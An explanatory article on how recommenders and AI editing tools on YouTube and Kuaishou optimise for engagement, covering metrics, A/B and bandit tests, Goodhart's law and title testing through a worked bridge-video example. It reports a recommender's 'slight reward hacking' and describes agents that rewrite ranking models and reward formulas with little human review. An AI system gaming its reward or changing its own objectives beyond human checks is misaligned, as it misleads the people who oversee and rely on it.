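# How AI editing and recommendation systems optimise content for engagement

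## The systems, the people and the measurements involved

Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing, ordering or altering media according to how audiences respond. Engagement here means behaviour that a platform can measure: clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. The practice uses two kinds of software, recommenders and editing agents. A recommender chooses and orders the items each user sees on a home page, in a feed or beside a playing video. An editing agent is AI software that uses audience data to propose, make, test or replace changes to the items themselves, for example to a video's title, pace, topic or thumbnail (the still image that represents it on the page). The people involved are the creators who make the videos, the viewers who watch them, and the advertisers who provide most of the funding.

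### One video from upload to recommendation

Suppose a creator makes a ten-minute video about a city that has closed its Mill Street bridge after inspectors found a crack in a main beam. An editing agent can influence the video before anyone else sees it. It might have suggested the topic, based on what the channel's audience already watches. It might also compare the draft with figures from older videos and recommend cutting a slow introduction, or write five titles and make five thumbnails. The creator picks one of each and uploads the video.

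The recommender then determines who sees the video. When someone opens YouTube, the recommender predicts how that person would respond to each of many candidate videos and ranks them with a formula based on those predictions. YouTube tells creators in its *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs* that a video competes with everything else the viewer might watch, including videos from other channels. The recommender often shows a video first to people who follow the channel. If they click and keep watching, it shows the video to people who don't.

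The recommender then revises its predictions using the record of who clicked and when they left, so the video reaches more or fewer people. The creator's analytics pages also display this record, and an editing agent can use it to change the title the next morning or plan the next video. The agent's edits and the recommender's choice of audience are therefore based on the same viewer behaviour. A title that draws more clicks can also lead the recommender to show the video more often.

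### Attention and income

Explanations of competition for attention usually start with a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. In the passages in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015), Simon begins with neighbours who bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Information uses up attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to allocate the attention available.

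Simon added that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. For example, if the creator of the bridge video spent 20 hours making it and 3,500 people watch for four minutes each, the audience spends about 233 hours watching it.

Simon was thinking about organisations, though, and his essay proposed a system that saves its user's time. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces the example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events picked up. The office bought faster printers, apparently without considering whether its officials could read any faster. A recommender does some of what Simon wanted, since it filters far more videos than anyone could look through. But a platform that sells advertising has a reason to keep its users longer, which conflicts with Simon's aim of saving their time.

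YouTube earned $11.2 billion in advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Cobb (2026), in *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. It pays creators 55% of net revenue from ads on a video's own page. Shorts, the platform's short videos, play one after another in a feed, and the ads between them belong to no particular video, so YouTube pools that money each month, allocates part of it to creators by their share of views, and pays them 45% of their allocation.

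Subscriptions reduce the dependence on advertising, but creators are still paid according to viewing. YouTube puts 30% of net revenue from its Premium subscription into a pool for creators, which it divides according to subscribers' watch time and views. Eligibility also depends on viewing. From February 2027, a new creator will need 8,000 qualifying hours of watch time in a year, or 20 million qualifying Shorts views in 90 days, to share in advertising and Premium revenue. PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) reports that both figures are double the old ones. The video about the bridge drew 233 hours of watch time, so a creator would need 35 equally popular videos in a year to reach 8,000 hours.

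### What the platform measures

YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives a worked example that can be applied to the bridge video. In its first days, the video gets 10,000 impressions, mainly among loyal fans, and 9% of those impressions lead to a click. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and the click rate has settled at 3.5%. The viewing figures in the table are invented to fit this example. The table assumes that every view began with an impression and that each viewer watched once.

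| Metric | Meaning | Bridge video |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | Showings of the title and thumbnail to a user | 100,000 |
| Click-through rate (CTR) | Share of impressions that lead to a click | 3,500 ÷ 100,000 = 3.5% |
| Watch time | Total time viewers spend watching | 14,000 minutes, or 233 hours |
| Average view duration | Watch time ÷ views | 14,000 ÷ 3,500 = 4 minutes |
| Audience retention | Share of viewers still watching at each moment | 60% at 30 seconds, 40% at 5 minutes, 14% at the end |
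| User retention | Share of people who return to the platform on later days | 2,800 of 3,500 within a week = 80% |

The last two metrics are easy to confuse. Audience retention applies to a single video, and a chart of it over the video's length is called a retention curve. User retention applies to the whole platform, so someone who abandons the bridge video after ten seconds still counts towards it if they open YouTube again the next day. Creators get a related figure for their own channels. As PPC Land explains, YouTube classes people who watched a channel in one to five months of the past year as casual viewers, and those who watched in more than six as regular viewers.

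If nobody skips or rewinds, average view duration equals the area under the retention curve. Joining the bridge video's points with straight lines gives 0.4 minutes for the first half-minute, 2.25 for the stretch up to minute five and 1.35 for the rest, which adds up to 4. This arithmetic explains much of the attention given to openings. If retention at 30 seconds rises from 60% to 70%, and the extra viewers later leave at the same rate as everyone else, the average rises by about 37 seconds without any change to the remaining nine and a half minutes of the video.

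CTR is easier to misread because a video's success can lower it. Here it fell from 9% to 3.5% as the video was shown beyond its fans. The fans supplied 900 clicks from the first 10,000 impressions, and the other 90,000 impressions brought 2,600 clicks, a rate of 2.9%. YouTube says half of all channels and videos have a CTR between 2% and 10%. The rate also depends on what counts as an impression, and YouTube counts one only when at least half the thumbnail is on screen for more than a second.

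Since August 24, 2026, YouTube has counted a "view" from the first frame, even when a video starts by itself because a cursor rests on its thumbnail. It now calls the older measure, which requires a click or some seconds of watching, an "engaged view". PPC Land pointed out that YouTube's documents were inconsistent about which of the two it would use to calculate average view duration for long videos. A thousand one-second hovers would raise the bridge video's public view count to 4,500, and dividing its watch time by that number would cut its average from 4 minutes to about 3.1. YouTube (2026) later stated that its calculation of CTR, average view duration and retention had not changed. The 3,500 views in the table are engaged views.

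### A/B tests and bandit algorithms

An A/B test shows different versions to randomly divided groups at the same time and compares a metric. The random split and the simultaneous timing both matter. If the creator had run one title for the first 10,000 impressions and another for the next 90,000, the second would have looked three times worse only because strangers saw it. YouTube warns creators about this kind of mistake. Suppose instead that 100,000 impressions are split evenly at random between two titles, and one gets a CTR of 3.5% and the other 3.8%. If the titles were equally good, chance would produce a gap that big in roughly one test in ninety. With 5,000 impressions each, chance would produce the same gap in about two tests in five, so the creator would learn very little.

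A bandit algorithm shifts traffic towards better-performing versions while still trying the others. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide the coins between finding out which pays best and playing it. One simple rule gives 90% of impressions to the current leader and picks a version at random for the rest. The A/B test above lost about 150 clicks by showing the weaker title 50,000 times. Once a bandit with this rule has found the better of two titles, it loses about 15 clicks per 100,000 impressions. But it collects data more slowly on the version it shows less, and it can go wrong if the audience changes midway, say from fans to strangers. It also has no natural end, which suits software that keeps adjusting a page for as long as people visit it.

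### How much the AI does without a person

At the lowest degree of automation, the AI gives advice that the creator is free to ignore. In *Transform your creative journey with the latest YouTube Studio updates*, Hanif (2025) announced a feature that suggests video topics to creators. By September 2026 the tools also commented on a draft's pace and storytelling, according to Begeek's *YouTube Studio* (2026).

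One degree up, the AI generates versions, and the creator chooses among finished titles, thumbnails or cuts. At the next degree, the AI tests versions on real viewers and picks a winner by some metric. This can happen even when a person made every option, as with the YouTube tool that compares up to three titles and thumbnails per video, which YouTube (2025) introduced as an extension of its thumbnail tests. At the highest degree, the AI replaces published material without the creator's approval. For example, it detects that clicks on the bridge video have fallen, writes a new title and publishes it. The task itself is not new, since YouTube's *Optimize & evolve your content* encourages creators to refresh old thumbnails themselves.

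Real products mix these degrees of automation. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) describes one platform's AI tools for drafting, thumbnails, testing and editing. For any of these products, it is probably most useful to ask who could catch a false title before it spreads. When AI gives advice or generates options, the creator reads the title before it goes out. In a test, the creator may have approved every version, but the audience's clicks determine which one is kept. When the system replaces titles automatically, viewers may be the only people who ever read the new title.

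### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All of this software is designed to increase a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. Watch time is a common proxy for benefit to the viewer, and a reasonable first guess, since people tend to stay with videos they like. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. This problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law.

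The breakdown can be mild or severe. Suppose an agent makes many cuts of the bridge video, and their watch time varies for two unrelated reasons: how useful each cut is, and how well it uses suspense or padding to keep people from leaving. If the two vary equally and follow the same bell-shaped distribution, on average half the lead of the cut with the most watch time will come from usefulness and half from delay. Viewers still benefit, but less than the metric suggests. The breakdown is worse when the two trade off. A cut that explains the crack at minute two serves viewers well but lets them leave, while one that promises the explanation at the start and withholds it until minute nine may gain watch time by wasting seven minutes of each viewer's time.

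In *Content tab analytics tips*, YouTube advises creators whose strongest moments come late in a video to move them earlier, because audiences shrink as a video goes on. YouTube also describes clickbait as the combination of a high click-through rate and low average view duration, and tells creators that its systems are less likely to recommend such videos. Considering view duration helps catch misleading titles when viewers leave disappointed, but not when the video keeps misled viewers watching to the end.

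YouTube's advice to creators also lists average view duration under "Satisfaction", although duration only records that people watched a video. A satisfaction signal, such as a survey answer, is evidence that they valued it. YouTube acknowledges in the same guidance that behaviour can be ambiguous, since a spike in the retention curve, where people replayed a moment, may mean that they enjoyed it or that they couldn't follow it.

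### Sensational framing and misleading framing

Critics of engagement optimisation often conflate sensational framing with misleading framing. Sensational framing heightens emotion, conflict or surprise, whether or not it is accurate. Misleading framing leads a reasonable viewer to a false belief about the content or the world, even if the wording is dull. Suppose engineers concluded that the Mill Street crack could have brought the bridge down. The headline "The crack that nearly dropped a bridge into the river" would then be sensational but arguably fair, while "Mill Street bridge closes for routine maintenance" would be calm but false. "They KNEW it would collapse" would be both sensational and misleading as the title of a video in which nobody knew that.

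Researchers need different evidence for sensationalism and deception. To measure sensationalism, they can count emotional words in thousands of headlines, or ask people to rate thumbnails for shock, without watching the videos. To show that a title misleads, they have to compare it with the video and with the facts, and ideally find out what viewers came to believe. A rise in angry words after a platform changes its ranking is therefore evidence of sensationalism, but on its own it is weak evidence of deception. Engagement data can't provide the missing evidence, because viewers who feel cheated by a title may leave early and lower the retention curve, but those who believe a false claim have no reason to leave.

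## How recommenders turn viewing into reach

Each time someone opens YouTube or finishes a video, a recommender picks a few videos out of billions to show them. The Mill Street bridge video gains its audience through thousands of these selections, and it has to get through the same steps each time.

### From billions of videos to one screen

A detailed ranking model is too slow to score a whole catalogue at every request. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users, receives more than 400,000 requests a second and has to answer each in under half a second, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Large platforms therefore select candidates first and rank only those, with further layers that apply safety and content policies, as *Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Outsiders have no access to the models, so most public knowledge of them comes from the companies'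 own research papers.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described this two-stage design at YouTube. The first stage produced hundreds of candidates, according to the reading notes *Covington 2016*. It represented each user and video as a list of numbers and looked for videos whose numbers were close to the user's. A user who often watches engineering videos would probably get the bridge video as a candidate. If the first stage misses it, the video gets no impression, however highly the ranking model would have scored it.

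The ranking stage predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes eight models at Kuaishou that predict watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. A formula multiplies each prediction by a weight between 0 and 4 and adds up the results. The app then shows the six videos with the highest totals. The table applies this formula to invented predictions for the bridge video and a rival video in which two guests argue about who let the beam crack.

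| | Bridge video | Rival video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a long view | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a like | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Score if the weights are 1, 2 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Score if the weights are 1, 2 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Doubling the weight on comments puts the argument first, although the videos and the viewer are the same as before.

A platform's screen layout determines which behaviour it can record. *KuaiRand* (2022), a dataset paper on Kuaishou logs, contrasts a page of thumbnails, where a click shows interest, with a feed that plays each video automatically. The feed has no clicks, so viewing time becomes one of the main signals. TikTok builds its feed from users' behaviour during each session, regardless of whom they know.

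Finally, the platform logs what it showed and what the user did, and engineers train the next version of the models on the log. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that one YouTube model trains on roughly 250 million examples every day. Such logs contain mostly items that earlier versions selected, so a recommender learns partly from its own selections.

### Expected watch time

YouTube's early recommender relied mainly on click-through rate, according to *Agentic AI*. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. Covington and Adams instead ranked videos by expected watch time per impression.

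They estimated it with a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome such as a click. The ordinary method counts every impression once. For a group of similar impressions, the odds it estimates, p/(1 − p), equal clicks divided by impressions without a click. The modified method weights each clicked impression by its watch time and each unclicked impression by one.

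Suppose a group has N impressions, k clicks and T minutes of watch time. Training looks for the p that minimises −T log p − (N − k) log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = T/(N − k).

The true watch time per impression is T/N, which is close to the learned odds when clicks are rare. With 1,000 impressions, 50 clicks and 200 minutes watched, the learned odds are 200/950 = 0.21, and the true figure is 0.20 minutes per impression. For the bridge video, the learned odds are 14,000/96,500 = 0.145, and the true figure is 0.140.

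The error grows with the click-through rate. At a rate of 50%, the odds would be twice the true figure. In a feed where every video plays automatically, there would be no unclicked impressions to divide by. The method suits a page of thumbnails, where viewers don't click on most of the videos they are shown.

Ranking by watch time penalises a misleading title only if viewers leave early enough to cancel out its extra clicks. A title that doubles clicks earns more watch time per impression whenever viewers stay more than half as long. The bridge video's honest title holds viewers for 4 minutes and earns 0.14 minutes per impression. A false title that doubles the clicks earns 0.105 minutes if viewers leave after 1.5 minutes, but 0.175 if they stay for 2.5.

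### The advantage of long videos

Expected watch time also favours long videos, an effect called duration bias. A viewer who abandons the ten-minute bridge video after four minutes adds four minutes to its total, while someone who watches all of a two-minute report on the same closure adds only two, even if they learned everything they wanted to know. This gives creators a reason to pad their videos.

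One correction is to predict the share of a video that people watch, which is 40% for the bridge video and 100% for the report. This tends to overcorrect, because almost anyone can finish a clip of a few seconds. Another is to compare each viewing with viewings of videos of similar length. If four minutes is longer than 60% of viewings of ten-minute videos, and two minutes is longer than 75% of viewings of two-minute videos, the report still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. But this gives every length the same average score, so it can't be used to judge whether long or short videos serve people better.

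Which of two recommenders looks better can depend on how engagement is measured. A study by He and colleagues compared two YouTube models and found that, for long-form videos, the newer model's recommendations brought 28% less watch time per view, which on its own would have made it look worse. But people watched a 32% larger share of each video, probably because the newer model picked shorter ones.

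### Ranking for several goals at once

By 2019 Google's researchers were ranking videos by several predictions at once. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a system whose competing objectives included engagement signals, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction signals, such as likes (notes, *Zhao 2019*).

Using one neural network for all predictions takes less computation than using a separate network for each, but training it to predict clicks can make it worse at predicting likes. Kumthekar and colleagues used a "mixture of experts", in which several small networks, the experts, process the same information. For each objective, a gate assigns the experts weights that add up to one. For example, the click prediction might draw 70% of its input from an expert that responds mostly to topic, while the like prediction draws mainly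 on a different expert. KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) explains that when the objectives are weakly related, this design's predictions worsen less than those of a fully shared network.

The same system corrected for a video's position on the page. People click the top video partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on raw clicks will overrate it. If the bridge video gets clicks from 5% of viewers in first place and would get 3% in fifth, the model may keep it first because of the extra clicks that position brought. Kumthekar and colleagues added a small side model that receives the position and device type during training and accounts for their effect. The main model then ranks videos without using position.

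The platform still has to decide how much weight to give each prediction. The *OneRec Technical Report* reports that Kuaishou has hundreds of goals, which come from users, creators and the platform, and describes hand-tuned weights as inaccurate and the same for everyone.

### Optimising for the next visit

Cai and colleagues set the weights with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Here, the action is choosing a set of eight weights at each request, based on the user's profile and recent behaviour. The main goal is to shorten the time until the user comes back. If someone closes the app at 10 p.m. and opens it at 7 a.m., the gap is nine hours, and the program looks for weights that reduce such gaps over many visits.

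The time a user takes to return is much harder to learn from than a click. It is known only hours later, it depends on the news and the day of the week, and very active users return quickly whatever they see. Cai and colleagues therefore divided the actual return time by a predicted one. A return after nine hours is a good result if the prediction was eighteen hours, and a poor one if it was six. They also trained separate programs for very active and less active users, and added immediate rewards for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares so that the programs could learn before the user returned.

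In a live experiment against an older method of searching for weights, the number of times users opened the app settled at 0.45% above the comparison group after 100 days. Daily users rose by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seventh-day retention by 0.063%. These effects are tiny for any one person, but Kuaishou's researchers consider a 0.01% change in retention statistically significant at their scale.

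Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction. Retention is arguably a better proxy than minutes watched, since a video that wastes someone's evening may put them off coming back. But people also return out of habit, and the experiment included no separate measure of whether they were glad they had. Because the program also received rewards for immediate engagement, the results don't show what optimising for return visits alone would do.

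### Generative recommenders

In 2025, researchers at YouTube and Kuaishou described generative recommenders, which learn to predict the next video in a viewing history much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. A catalogue of billions of videos is far too large to use as a vocabulary, so both companies turn each video into a short sequence of codes, called a semantic ID. The first code is broad and later ones are narrower, so similar videos have the same first codes. The bridge video's first code might cover local news and its second code might cover transport.

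YouTube's version, PLUM, starts from Gemini, Google's family of language models. He et al. trained it further on viewing histories and video information, including titles, descriptions and captions. They then trained it to produce the semantic IDs of videos that people then clicked. A handcrafted reward determined which clicks appeared most often in the training data. PLUM only selects candidate videos, and a separate stage ranks them.

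PLUM spreads impressions across more videos than the older model does. He et al. counted how many different videos made up 95% of each model's impressions, and PLUM's total was 2.6 times the older model's for long-form videos and 13 times for Shorts. That probably helps small channels get a first audience. In live tests, they added PLUM's candidates to the existing pool and gave the comparison group an equal number of extra candidates from the older model. Views of long-form videos rose by 0.80% and YouTube's satisfaction measure by 0.06%, while for Shorts both rose by 0.39%.

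Kuaishou's system, OneRec, merges selection and ranking. One model generates 512 candidates, and a second picks among them by a "preference score" learned from viewing, likes and other behaviour. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, time spent in the app rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on its Lite version, and the company expanded OneRec to about a quarter of requests. Most of the gain depended on the second model. Without it, the system roughly matched the old one on time spent, and likes on the main app fell by 2%.

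The OneRec team also tried rewarding the generator only for the predicted chance that a user would view a video. When the generator produced 32 candidates, watch time was 3.17% higher than with the old system, but people viewed 9.87% fewer videos, so they spent about 14% longer on each one on average. Without the reward, watch time was up 1.62% and the number of videos viewed was down 4.18%. The reward didn't have this effect with 512 candidates, but the team still warned that higher viewing time doesn't necessarily mean good recommendations. Training with the preference score instead raised watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed, all by less than 1%.

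Another of the team's experiments is a small example of Goodhart's law. Letting the model train on its own latest output raised the predicted viewing score by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The team attributed the difference to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to score well without achieving the goal. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) identifies reward hacking as a weakness of relying on learned reward models alone, and the revised system it describes is also meant to learn from real users' feedback.

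OneRec also increased the exposure of "viral content farms", accounts that mostly post clipped and repurposed videos of uneven quality. The team then reduced the reward for these videos once they exceeded a set share of recommendations. Their exposure fell by 9.59% while watch time held steady. In this case the platform could reduce material it considered harmful with little loss of engagement, but only after someone had noticed the problem and written a rule.

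### Agents that redesign the recommender

Google has since begun to automate part of the engineers' work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that rewrite parts of the model that ranks videos on YouTube. The agents may change the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), the architecture (the structure of the model's network) and the reward definition (the formula for what counts as a good outcome).

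One agent works on past data. It runs every five minutes, proposing changes, writing the code, and training and scoring trial models. A second agent runs once a day and works with live traffic. It ranks the proposals, starts A/B tests on the best and stops tests that look unpromising. Both agents consult a shared journal of earlier results. Human engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

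The agent scores a new optimiser or architecture offline by the model's prediction error. That doesn't work for a new reward, because changing the reward changes what the model has to predict. A reward based only on clicks would score better than one that also included satisfaction, because clicks alone are easier to predict. For new rewards, the agent uses other proxies, such as how closely the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time.

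Live tests then measure each change against what Wang and colleagues call "north star" business metrics. They don't name these metrics, and they describe the aim as long-term user satisfaction in some places and long-term user engagement in others. The results below therefore can't show whether viewers were better off or just watched more. The first four changes apply to one part of YouTube and the last to another.

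| Change | Effect on YouTube-wide metric | Effect on metric for that part of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| Network with a new gating structure | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| Reward formula with an added signal | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| Retuned settings in the reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |
| New network design | +0.08% | +1.10% |

On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the changes that engineers had launched by hand in the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the local one. Three of the nine changes that Wang and colleagues list had no statistically significant effect across YouTube. But the agents ran about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for people, and their language-model costs were about $20,000 over six months. In two weeks, they also found reward settings that engineers had failed to find for months.

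The new reward formula is probably the most consequential item in the table. The agent added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, so it changed the proxy as well as the model trained to maximise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do better on a badly defined reward while making users less satisfied, and they rely on the live metrics to catch this. If those metrics mostly measure engagement, they will miss drops in satisfaction that don't reduce engagement. Testing changes faster also produces more false positives, since out of 100 useless changes, two or three would look like significant gains on any one metric by chance.

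Other researchers want to fully automate changes to recommenders. *EvoRec* (2026) presents four agents that research, code and coordinate these changes "without human intervention" and store lessons from each round for the next.

### Why creators objected to the new view count

The view count YouTube displays under a video follows different rules from the data in its ranking models, and the difference grew in 2026. In August, YouTube began counting views of long videos from the first frame, as it had for Shorts since March 2025. According to PPC Land, YouTube said creators had found the different systems confusing, and it hoped a common measure would help them show sponsors their true scale. YouTube never published the old threshold for long videos. *Your YouTube views are about to go up, but there's a catch* (McNeal, 2026) gives it as 30 seconds, but *YouTube Will Mimic the Dishonest View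 Counts of Other Social Video Platforms* describes that figure as a rule of thumb.

A week before the change, *YouTube view metrics overhaul sparks creator backlash over clickbait* (Shah, 2026) reported that the announcement had drawn a backlash from creators over clickbait. Others feared a flood of "AI slop", or cheap, mass-produced AI videos, according to *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez). Because a brief hover now counts as a view, a lurid thumbnail can make a video look popular even if nobody wants to watch it.

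The direct incentive is weaker than that suggests. YouTube says its recommendations haven't changed and creators' earnings still depend on engaged viewing, so brief hovers don't bring creators more impressions or more pay from the platform. The new counts can affect sponsorship more, because brands often pay per thousand views. At $20 per thousand, a sponsor would have paid $70 for the bridge video's 3,500 engaged views. If 1,000 hovers raise the public count to 4,500, the same deal costs $90 and reaches no more people who chose to watch. Sponsors may learn to trust the new figures less, but that would hurt creators whose viewers do stay.

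On November 16, YouTube also began adding "co-views", an estimate of how many people are watching together on a television. A statistical model produces the estimate without using cameras or microphones, according to Press Publish's *YouTube Changed What Counts as Views (Again)* (2026). Co-views don't affect creators' earnings from YouTube either. If the model added 500 people to the bridge video's audience, the video's page would show 5,000 views, of which 3,500 would be engaged views. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, and other organisations are asking platforms to agree on what a view is.

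## Generating and testing titles and thumbnails

On a page of recommendations, viewers decide what to watch from little more than a title and a thumbnail, which creators call a video's packaging. Colin and Samir, two creators who host a show about the business, wrote in a 2025 post for YouTube that "packaging is everything". Software can now do every step of choosing it. An AI produces candidates, and the platform splits viewers among them, uses a metric to pick the winner, and shows it to everyone.

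### How the AI makes candidates

YouTube began offering AI suggestions for titles and thumbnails in September 2024. In July 2026 it added image generation to Ask Studio, the chat assistant in its software for creators. A creator asks for a thumbnail and can then change its text, colours or layout by chatting. According to PPC Land, the assistant works from the video's transcript and the channel's earlier posts, and the creator can ask for a style, such as high-energy. YouTube promises images tailored to the video's themes and the creator's style.

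The transcript gives the assistant a fair idea of the topic, but a generated image can still show events the transcript doesn't describe. The Mill Street transcript would include the engineers' conclusion that the crack could have brought the bridge down. If asked for something high-energy, an image generator might draw the bridge lying in the river, and the creator would have to notice that this never happened. YouTube labels some realistic AI-generated content, but PPC Land noted that the July announcement didn't address whether AI-made thumbnails need a label.

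Matching a channel's style can also make the candidates less useful for testing, because images modelled on the same past videos will tend to look alike. YouTube warns that tests of similar versions take longer and may end without a winner. In 2024, it advised creators to start with large differences, such as layout, and then test details like facial expressions or clothing colour if needed. A creator who wants an informative test may have to ask the assistant for something unlike the channel's usual work.

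The AI can also suggest new titles or thumbnails for videos that are already public. IT之家's *YouTube推出全新AI智能体，能帮创作者“翻红”老视频* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an agent that does this after searching a channel's past videos for ones that are regaining attention, fit current news or have started to go viral. If another city closed a bridge next year, the agent might propose a new title for the Mill Street video. The new title could help people find a useful explanation, but a careless one could make them think the video was about the new closure.

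### How YouTube's test works

YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* sets out the rules for a test that covers most long-form videos. The creator supplies up to three titles, three thumbnails or three combinations of the two. YouTube shows them to different viewers at the same time, and PPC Land reports that each version gets an equal share. The test lasts up to two weeks. YouTube may also show a small control group only the default title and thumbnail, and it leaves that group out of the calculation. If the creator changes the title or thumbnail partway through, the test stops.

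YouTube compares the versions by watch time per impression and reports each one's share of the total. If one title earns 0.30 minutes per impression and another earns 0.20, for example, their shares are 60% and 40%. There are three possible results:

| Result | Meaning | What YouTube then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | One version did better by a statistically significant margin | The winning version |
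| Performed Same | All versions did about equally well | The version the creator uploaded first |
| Inconclusive | The test found no strong statistical difference | The version the creator uploaded first |

The creator can overrule any of these results, but the default makes upload order matter. An exaggerated title uploaded first stays in place unless another version clearly beats it.

YouTube tells creators that it's normal for a test to have no winner. It attributes this to small differences between versions and small audiences, and the use of watch time as the metric probably contributes too. Watch time takes more data to compare than clicks because viewing times range from a few seconds to the whole video, while a click either happens or doesn't.

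In the earlier example, two titles with 50,000 impressions each had CTRs of 3.5% and 3.8%, a gap that chance would produce in about one test in ninety. Now suppose that viewers stay for four minutes on average with either title, and that the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of their viewing times is also four minutes. The titles then earn 0.140 and 0.152 minutes per impression. If p is the click-through rate, μ the average viewing time and σ its standard deviation, the variance of watch time per impression is

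p(σ² + μ²) − p²μ².

This comes to about 1.15 here. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 1.15/50,000) = 0.0068, so the gap of 0.012 is about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in thirteen. Researchers usually require that probability to be at most one in twenty, so the same 100,000 impressions would identify a winner on clicks but not on watch time.

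Testing also reduces views while it runs, because weaker versions get as many impressions as the best one. YouTube therefore recommends trying the tool on older videos first, where a weak version loses the channel fewer views.

The result may not hold once the video reaches people beyond the channel's fans. In 2024, YouTube advised creators to test immediately to learn how their core audience reacts, then again at least 72 hours after publication to reach more casual viewers. A title like "Mill Street, part two" might do well with fans in the first test but poorly with casual viewers in the second.

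Shorts are excluded from this testing. According to PPC Land's account of the July 2026 changes, 99.9% of Shorts views in January 2025 began in the Shorts feed, which shows no thumbnails. Creators in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme can now upload their own thumbnails for Shorts, mainly to improve how their channel pages look, but can't test them against each other.

Creators have run more than 40 million tests of titles and thumbnails since YouTube officially launched its testing tool in 2024, according to YouTube's Aparna Pappu, quoted in *Next Year, YouTube Will Allow Testing Different Versions of the Same Video* (Heer, 2026). Pappu also announced similar tests for alternative cuts of a video. In September 2025, YouTube put the total at over 15 million, counting from 2023, when the tool covered only thumbnails. The tool is clearly popular, but the total doesn't measure how many tests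 found a winner or how much the winning versions gained.

### Why YouTube chose watch time

YouTube gives two reasons for judging tests by watch time rather than clicks. One is that a good title and thumbnail show people what they would be watching, so they don't start videos they don't want. The other, from its 2024 advice, is that too much emphasis on click-through rate could lead to clickbait, which could "tank retention" and hurt a video's performance. Search Engine Journal quoted a similar explanation from the company, that it wanted thumbnails to bring creators the most viewer engagement.

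The two reasons conflict when people stay for a video that wastes their time, because the creator gains from every extra minute.

YouTube's general advice for creators is less consistent about clicks. In *Thumbnail & title tips*, YouTube tells them to make titles accurate, because viewers may otherwise stop watching, which can make the video harder to discover. It also suggests that images of widely relatable emotions, "like a shocked face", can attract casual viewers, and recommends measuring titles and thumbnails by click-through rate in the first 24 hours. A creator who uses that measure could keep a thumbnail that would lose YouTube's own test.

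Many third-party tools also use click-through rate (CTR), and they often run the versions one after another instead of at the same time. YouTube warns that these tools may pick different winners than its own test does.

### When a misleading thumbnail wins

Suppose the creator makes a second video, about the repair of the Mill Street bridge, and tests two thumbnails. The accurate one shows engineers fixing a steel plate over the crack. The misleading one shows the bridge in the river, although it never fell. The accurate thumbnail has a CTR of 5%, and viewers who click it watch for 6 minutes on average. The misleading one has a CTR of 8%, and the test result depends on how long its viewers watch.

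| Thumbnail | CTR | Average viewing | Watch time per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 6 minutes | 0.30 minutes |
| Misleading, if viewers leave early | 8% | 3 minutes | 0.24 minutes |
| Misleading, at break-even | 8% | 3.75 minutes | 0.30 minutes |
| Misleading, if viewers stay longer | 8% | 4.5 minutes | 0.36 minutes |

Suppose an honest thumbnail has a click-through rate (CTR) of 5% and its viewers watch for 6 minutes on average, while a misleading one has a CTR of 8%. A test based on CTR would pick the misleading thumbnail. The honest one yields 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 minutes of watch time per impression, so a watch-time test would pick it if the misled viewers stay for less than 0.30/0.08 = 3.75 minutes on average. This improves on counting clicks, because the misleading thumbnail must hold its viewers for more than 62.5% as long as the honest one to win.

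But a misleading thumbnail can still win on watch time when some of its viewers leave in disgust. Suppose an honest thumbnail and a misleading one get 10,000 impressions each. The honest one attracts 500 viewers who watch for 6 minutes each, a total of 3,000 minutes. The misleading one attracts 800. Of these, 500 would have clicked on either picture and also watch for 6 minutes each. The other 300 came to see a collapsed bridge and leave disappointed after 30 seconds, but they still add 150 minutes. The misleading thumbnail therefore wins by 3,150 minutes to 3,000.

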